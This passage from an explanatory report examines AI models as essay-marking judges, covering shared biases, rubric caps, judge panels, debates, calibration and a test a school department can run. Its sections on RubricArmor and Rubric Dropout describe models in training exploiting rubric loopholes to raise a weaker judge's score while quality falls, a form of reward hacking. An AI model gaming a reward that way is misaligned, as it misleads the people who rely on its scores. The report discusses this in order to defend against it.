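Suppose marker *j* adds $b + u_j$ marks for polished prose, where *b* is the average bonus among markers and $u_j$ is that marker's departure from it. A student whose polished essays go to *n* different markers gets an average bonus of

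$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j$$

If *b* is 2 and the departures have a standard deviation of 3, the average bonus over nine markers will usually be between 1 and 3. A model with a bonus of 5 would give the student 5 extra marks every time. But averaging over more markers reduces only the biases on which people differ. It never removes *b*, and Armstrong's academics may well have shared their preference for harder prose.

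Some evidence suggests that models share errors. In the OPRAISE study, the models agreed with one another much more closely than with the human markers. In the persuasion study, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, higher than any model's kappa with the posters. Part of that gap probably arises because individual posters are unpredictable, which limits models' agreement with them but not with one another. Neither study measured how strongly human markers' errors correlate, so neither shows that people's errors are more varied than models'.

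Models differ in severity. On the GCSE English essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were close to neutral. But if the models all undervalue the same kind of essay, a student who writes that kind is at a disadvantage whichever model does the marking.

Human markers may also be less independent than the reply assumes. Exam boards hold them to a common standard, which reduces random differences but could also spread a shared preference. Variety among markers helps a student only when several people's marks count. If one person marks a single essay, the result still depends on that marker's preferences.

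## Which safeguards make the scores more trustworthy?

A department can change the rubric, the judge's task or the number of judges, and it can have people check the marks. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on thousands of school essays, but others only on chatbot answers.

### Caps and negative criteria

In the ten-criterion example, the essay with the logical gap scored higher than the sound one, 0.80 to 0.70, because its points for breadth made up for a failed inference. Capping the score of any essay whose conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence would prevent this. With a cap of 0.50, a judge that makes no mistakes would give the essay with the gap 0.50 and the sound essay still 0.70.

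Now suppose that the judge misses each of the two faults half the time. When it catches the bad inference, the essay gets 0.50. When it misses it, the essay earns full points for that criterion and, on average, half the points for avoiding unsupported claims, which brings it to 0.95. Its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.725$$

This average is still above 0.70, because the cap works only when the judge detects the fault. The cap does improve the ranking in a way the average doesn't show, since the sound essay now ranks first half the time instead of never. But the same flawed essay now gets either 0.50 or at least 0.90, depending on whether the judge notices the gap.

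If *m* is the chance of missing each fault, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.4*m* + 0.1*m*². It falls below 0.70 only if *m* is under about 0.45, so the judge has to catch at least 55% of such faults. False alarms raise that figure, because a wrongly applied cap lowers the sound essay's score by 0.20. The maths judge with the fewest false alarms still reported errors in about 40% of correct solutions. At that rate, the sound essay would average 0.62, and the judge would have to catch about 72% of faults. Until a department knows its judge's error rates, sending a capped essay to a human marker is safer than lowering its mark automatically.

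A negative criterion, which subtracts points for a fault, helps only if it deducts more than the reward it replaces or covers a fault that the rubric left out. For example, a new deduction of 0.15 for "treats something as necessary because it came first" would lower the score of the essay with the gap from 0.80 to 0.65. With the judge that misses half of all faults, the expected score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.825.

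Teachers usually know which mistakes students make on a particular question, so they can choose deductions for those mistakes. But Pol and Xie found that rephrasing a history rubric in negative terms lowered the scores that models gave. A teacher who adds several deductions should therefore re-mark some old essays and check that the pass mark still makes sense.

### Rubrics used in training

RubricArmor is a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops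 early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The rubrics were tested on how often they gave the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine sets of questions on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt to 77.1% for the improved rubrics. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

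RubricArmor needs many model calls for each rubric, and it can fix only the defects that the confirming model recognises. If that model also overlooks logical gaps, the rubric will keep rewarding essays that contain them. None of RubricArmor's tests used essays, but a teacher can apply the idea by hand with little effort, by writing a bad essay that meets every criterion and revising the rubric until the essay fails. The fluent essay on the revolt comes close to being such an essay, since it met eight of the ten criteria.

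*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. An earlier method called RIFL instead adds a fixed set of negative criteria, which someone has to write, to cover known failings.

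The researchers trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge and used a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track quality on separate questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest science model peaked and then fell by 21.5 points, even as the weaker judge's scores kept rising. Leaving out about half the criteria during training reduced the fall to 16.4 points. On the medical questions, however, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Dropout also can't reward sound inference if no criterion covers it, and it has no use in marking, where every student should be graded on the same rubric.

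### Simple and elaborate prompts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed rubric or a better prompt helps a judge. Their paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods, four of them on 235 argumentative essays by American school students. Of these four, the simplest gave the judge the human markers' rubric in a single prompt. In the other three, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, a model split it into a tree of weighted criteria, or software searched for a better prompt. The table shows each method's average error, adjusted for the length of the scale, so lower is better.

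| Judge | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Tree of criteria | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.300 |

The original rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, with four of the five judges. Its lead over the rewritten version was mostly too small to matter, but the optimised prompt did far worse with all four OpenAI models. The software had tuned that prompt on artificial essays that GPT-4.1 wrote to match target scores, and Dev and colleagues suspect that this fitted the prompt to the quirks of those essays. Their headline result is that a single rubric cuts error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That result comes from tests on harmful chatbot answers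 and on ordering DNA, with weaker judges as the baseline, so it isn't evidence about essays.

The fifth method, sending a separate request for each item, was tried only on biology tasks. On 48 written answers, it reduced error for the three weaker models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), but slightly increased error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is a newer comparison that uses nine sets of human-marked texts, including one of essays by learners of English. Judging each criterion separately cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, with little visible gain in accuracy. The language models significantly outperformed Jev, the decision model used for comparison, in four of 27 tests when they judged criteria separately and in three when they read the whole rubric. Judging criteria separately may still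 be worth the extra cost if students receive a mark for each criterion, since Sunkavalli found that it roughly halved the halo effect.

More reasoning didn't clearly help either. At a high reasoning setting, the same judges cost about 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as at their default settings, and they significantly outperformed Jev in only two of the 27 tests. But they already did some reasoning by default, so the experiment can't show how they compare with judges that don't reason at all. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost and because their answers are harder to reproduce. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, reasoning helped judges follow an explicit rule, which suggests it will be most useful when the rubric already specifies how to treat an essay with a failed inference.

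### Quoting evidence before scoring

RULERS requires the judge to support its scores with quotations. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe a process with three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which then stays the same for every text.
2. The judge rates each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes sentences from the text. A program checks that the quotations really appear there.
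3. A regression, fitted to 200 texts that people have already marked, converts the ratings into a final score.

The largest test used 7,421 argumentative student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows the agreement (QWK) between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the human scores.

| Method | Without calibration | Calibrated on 200 essays |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.541 |
| Another checklist method, CheckEval | 0.463 | 0.546 |
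| RULERS | Not reported | 0.708 |

This is a large improvement, and calibration alone doesn't explain it. But the comparison favours RULERS somewhat, because its regression could combine several scores for each essay, while the other methods had only one. The quotations seem to contribute little to accuracy. Without them, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.683, a difference smaller than the margin of error. RULERS also used 3.4 times as much text per essay as a prompt asking for one overall score.

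Quotations are more useful to a person checking the judge's work. A teacher can see which sentence earned the points for "uses a primary source". However, the program confirms only that the quoted words are in the essay, not that they justify the score. The judge also can't quote a premise that the essay leaves out.

These results seem to contradict RAND's, in which elaborate methods did worse. The difference may arise because Hong and colleagues fitted their regression to real human scores, while Dev and colleagues tuned their more complex methods on artificial essays. The two teams also used different measures, and a judge can achieve a low average error by staying near the middle of the scale.

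### Rebuilding the argument and checking sources

A judge can look for logical gaps directly by listing the essay's main claim, the grounds for it and the warrant that connects them before giving a mark. A similar two-step method from Zhao and colleagues worked well on short answers, but at more than five times the cost. Nobody has shown that it works as well on long essays.

The main risk is that the judge will add missing premises as it reconstructs the argument and then find no gap. The instructions should require it to quote every premise the writer stated and to list separately those it supplied. A historian can read that list in a minute and decide which premises needed defending.

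Checking citations also requires a separate step, because a judge given only the essay can't check what its sources contain. A program can retrieve each source and ask the judge whether the source supports the claim it is cited for, as Onweller and colleagues did with AI-written reports. This takes at least one request per citation and is harder for history essays, which often cite books and archives that aren't online. A marker could instead check the two or three citations the thesis depends on and make no claim about the rest.

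### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, asking several and taking the majority verdict seems sensible. The gain depends on whether they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a reliability audit from July 2026, measured this on sets of paired chatbot answers. Let *p* be a judge's overall accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between errors in different votes. The chance *q* of a correct vote varies from one pair to another, and a panel of three is right with probability

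$$P = E\left[3q^2 - 2q^3\right], \qquad q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 78.4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right only 70.4% of the time, so the two extra judges barely improve accuracy.

The audit found correlations of about that size or higher. When the same model voted repeatedly on deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

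The OPRAISE models also shared errors, which limited the benefit of averaging their scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

Agreement within a panel can also create false confidence. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, treat each judge's scores on a set of texts as an arrow. The angle between two arrows depends on the correlation *r* between the scores:

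$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

If each set of scores is drawn as an arrow, an angle of 0° between two arrows means perfect correlation and 90° means none. Averaging several judges' scores brings the result closer to the human scores when the judges' arrows point in different directions around the human arrow, but if they all lean the same way, the average does too.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations.

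| Quality | Between models | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

When rating acceptable language, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller when rating whether an answer met the task's requirements, which raters could largely verify. Combining judges moved the scores towards the models' consensus rather than the human one. The answers were not essays, but marking an argument is probably more like judging subjective qualities than checking requirements.

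### Debates between judges

Letting judges discuss a text could correct errors that voting can't. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August on 600 Korean essays. Two people had each marked the essays from 1 to 5 on content, organisation and expression. In the main version, a strict judge and a lenient one read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds, and the final mark was the average of their scores. The table averages the results for six small and medium-sized models.

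| Method | Average mark | Typical error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.49 | – | – |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.504 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.499 |
| Debate, two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.451 |
| Debate, strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.424 |

A single neutral judge did best on both measures, even though each debate used ten judgements instead of one. In the debates, the strict judge tended to win the argument, so the two roles did not balance out. Telling a single judge to be strict lowered the marks by about 0.6 points but did not improve the ranking of the essays.

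The July audit found some large gains from debate, but mainly when a weak model debated a much stronger one. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% accuracy after debating GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% by itself, so a user could have skipped the debate and used GLM-5.1 alone. The software also counted unreadable first-round responses as votes for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the apparent gain may have come from fixing unreadable responses.

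### Calibration and comparative judgement

Calibration, which adjusts a judge's marks to match those of local markers, needs few essays if the judge gives one overall score. In Hong and colleagues' test on student essays, 50 human-marked essays improved that score's agreement with human markers as much as 200 did. Agreement for RULERS rose slightly, from 0.693 with 50 essays to 0.708 with 200. But on essays by learners of English, agreement for the single overall score kept rising with more marked essays, from 0.240 without calibration to 0.286 with 50 and 0.344 with 100.

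The marked essays should come from the same course, since the OPRAISE models' errors differed between universities. Calibration has two limits that more data won't remove. Shifting or stretching the marks can't change the order of the essays, so a fluent essay that ranks above a sound one will stay there. And if the local markers overrate polished prose, the calibrated judge will too.

A department can improve the human side with comparative judgement. Markers don't give marks but repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model places all the essays on one scale. In the common Bradley–Terry model, if essays A and B have qualities *a* and *b*, then

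$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

In comparative judgement, each essay is compared with several others, usually by several markers. A marker who is harsh with everyone does no damage, because harshness doesn't change which essay is better. If each of 30 essays is compared ten times, the markers make 150 choices instead of the 435 needed to compare every pair. No More Marking, a British company, sells a comparative judgement service to schools, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

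Comparative judgement produces a ranking but no separate marks for reasoning, evidence or style. It also does not remove any preference that all the markers share. It is therefore more useful for producing a reliable overall ranking to test a model against than for finding logical gaps.

### Human review of disagreements

Having people review only the essays on which models disagree saves time but misses the errors that models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes on graded criteria. Three language models repeated the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. A reviewer who saw only disagreements would have missed most of these mistakes. Some of the 84 may not have been clear mistakes, because human raters had also disagreed about many of the texts.

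Reviewers should therefore also mark a random sample of the essays on which the models agree. If 10% of those essays have seriously wrong marks, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers should mark the sample before they see the models' scores, or the scores may influence them.

### A test for a department

A department can measure its own judge with matched pairs before using it on students' work.

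1. Choose 30 past essays from the course, covering the full range of marks, and have two people mark each one independently.
2. Make three altered copies of each essay. In one, change a single surface feature, such as vocabulary, and keep the argument the same. In another, create one logical gap, for instance by changing "print helped the rebels" to "without print there would have been no revolt". In the last, add loaded wording but keep the same claims and evidence, and include essays from both sides of a debate.
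3. Have two colleagues who don't know which version is the original confirm that each edit changed only what it should. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Mark every version in a separate request, with the prompt and rubric that the department plans to use. Mark the originals twice to measure noise.

| Test | Desired result | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | The mark for reasoning stays the same | Average change in that mark, next to the change when the original is marked again |
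| Logical gap | The mark for reasoning falls, and so does the total | Share of gaps caught, share of sound originals wrongly flagged, and average fall in both marks |
| Slant | The mark for reasoning stays the same on both sides | Average change for each side separately |
| Originals | The marks match those of the human markers | QWK with each marker and between the two markers, average difference, and spread of the marks |

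The department should decide what results it would accept before running the test, and report a 95% confidence interval for each average. If the changes in marks have a standard deviation of 5 points, 30 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect a 5-point bonus for vocabulary, but not a 1-point bonus.

The record should include the model's version and settings, the number of responses the software couldn't read, and how it handled them. Each new version of the model should be tested again, since it may be no more accurate than the last. In the July audit, accuracy didn't improve significantly from one release to the next across four successive MiniMax releases.
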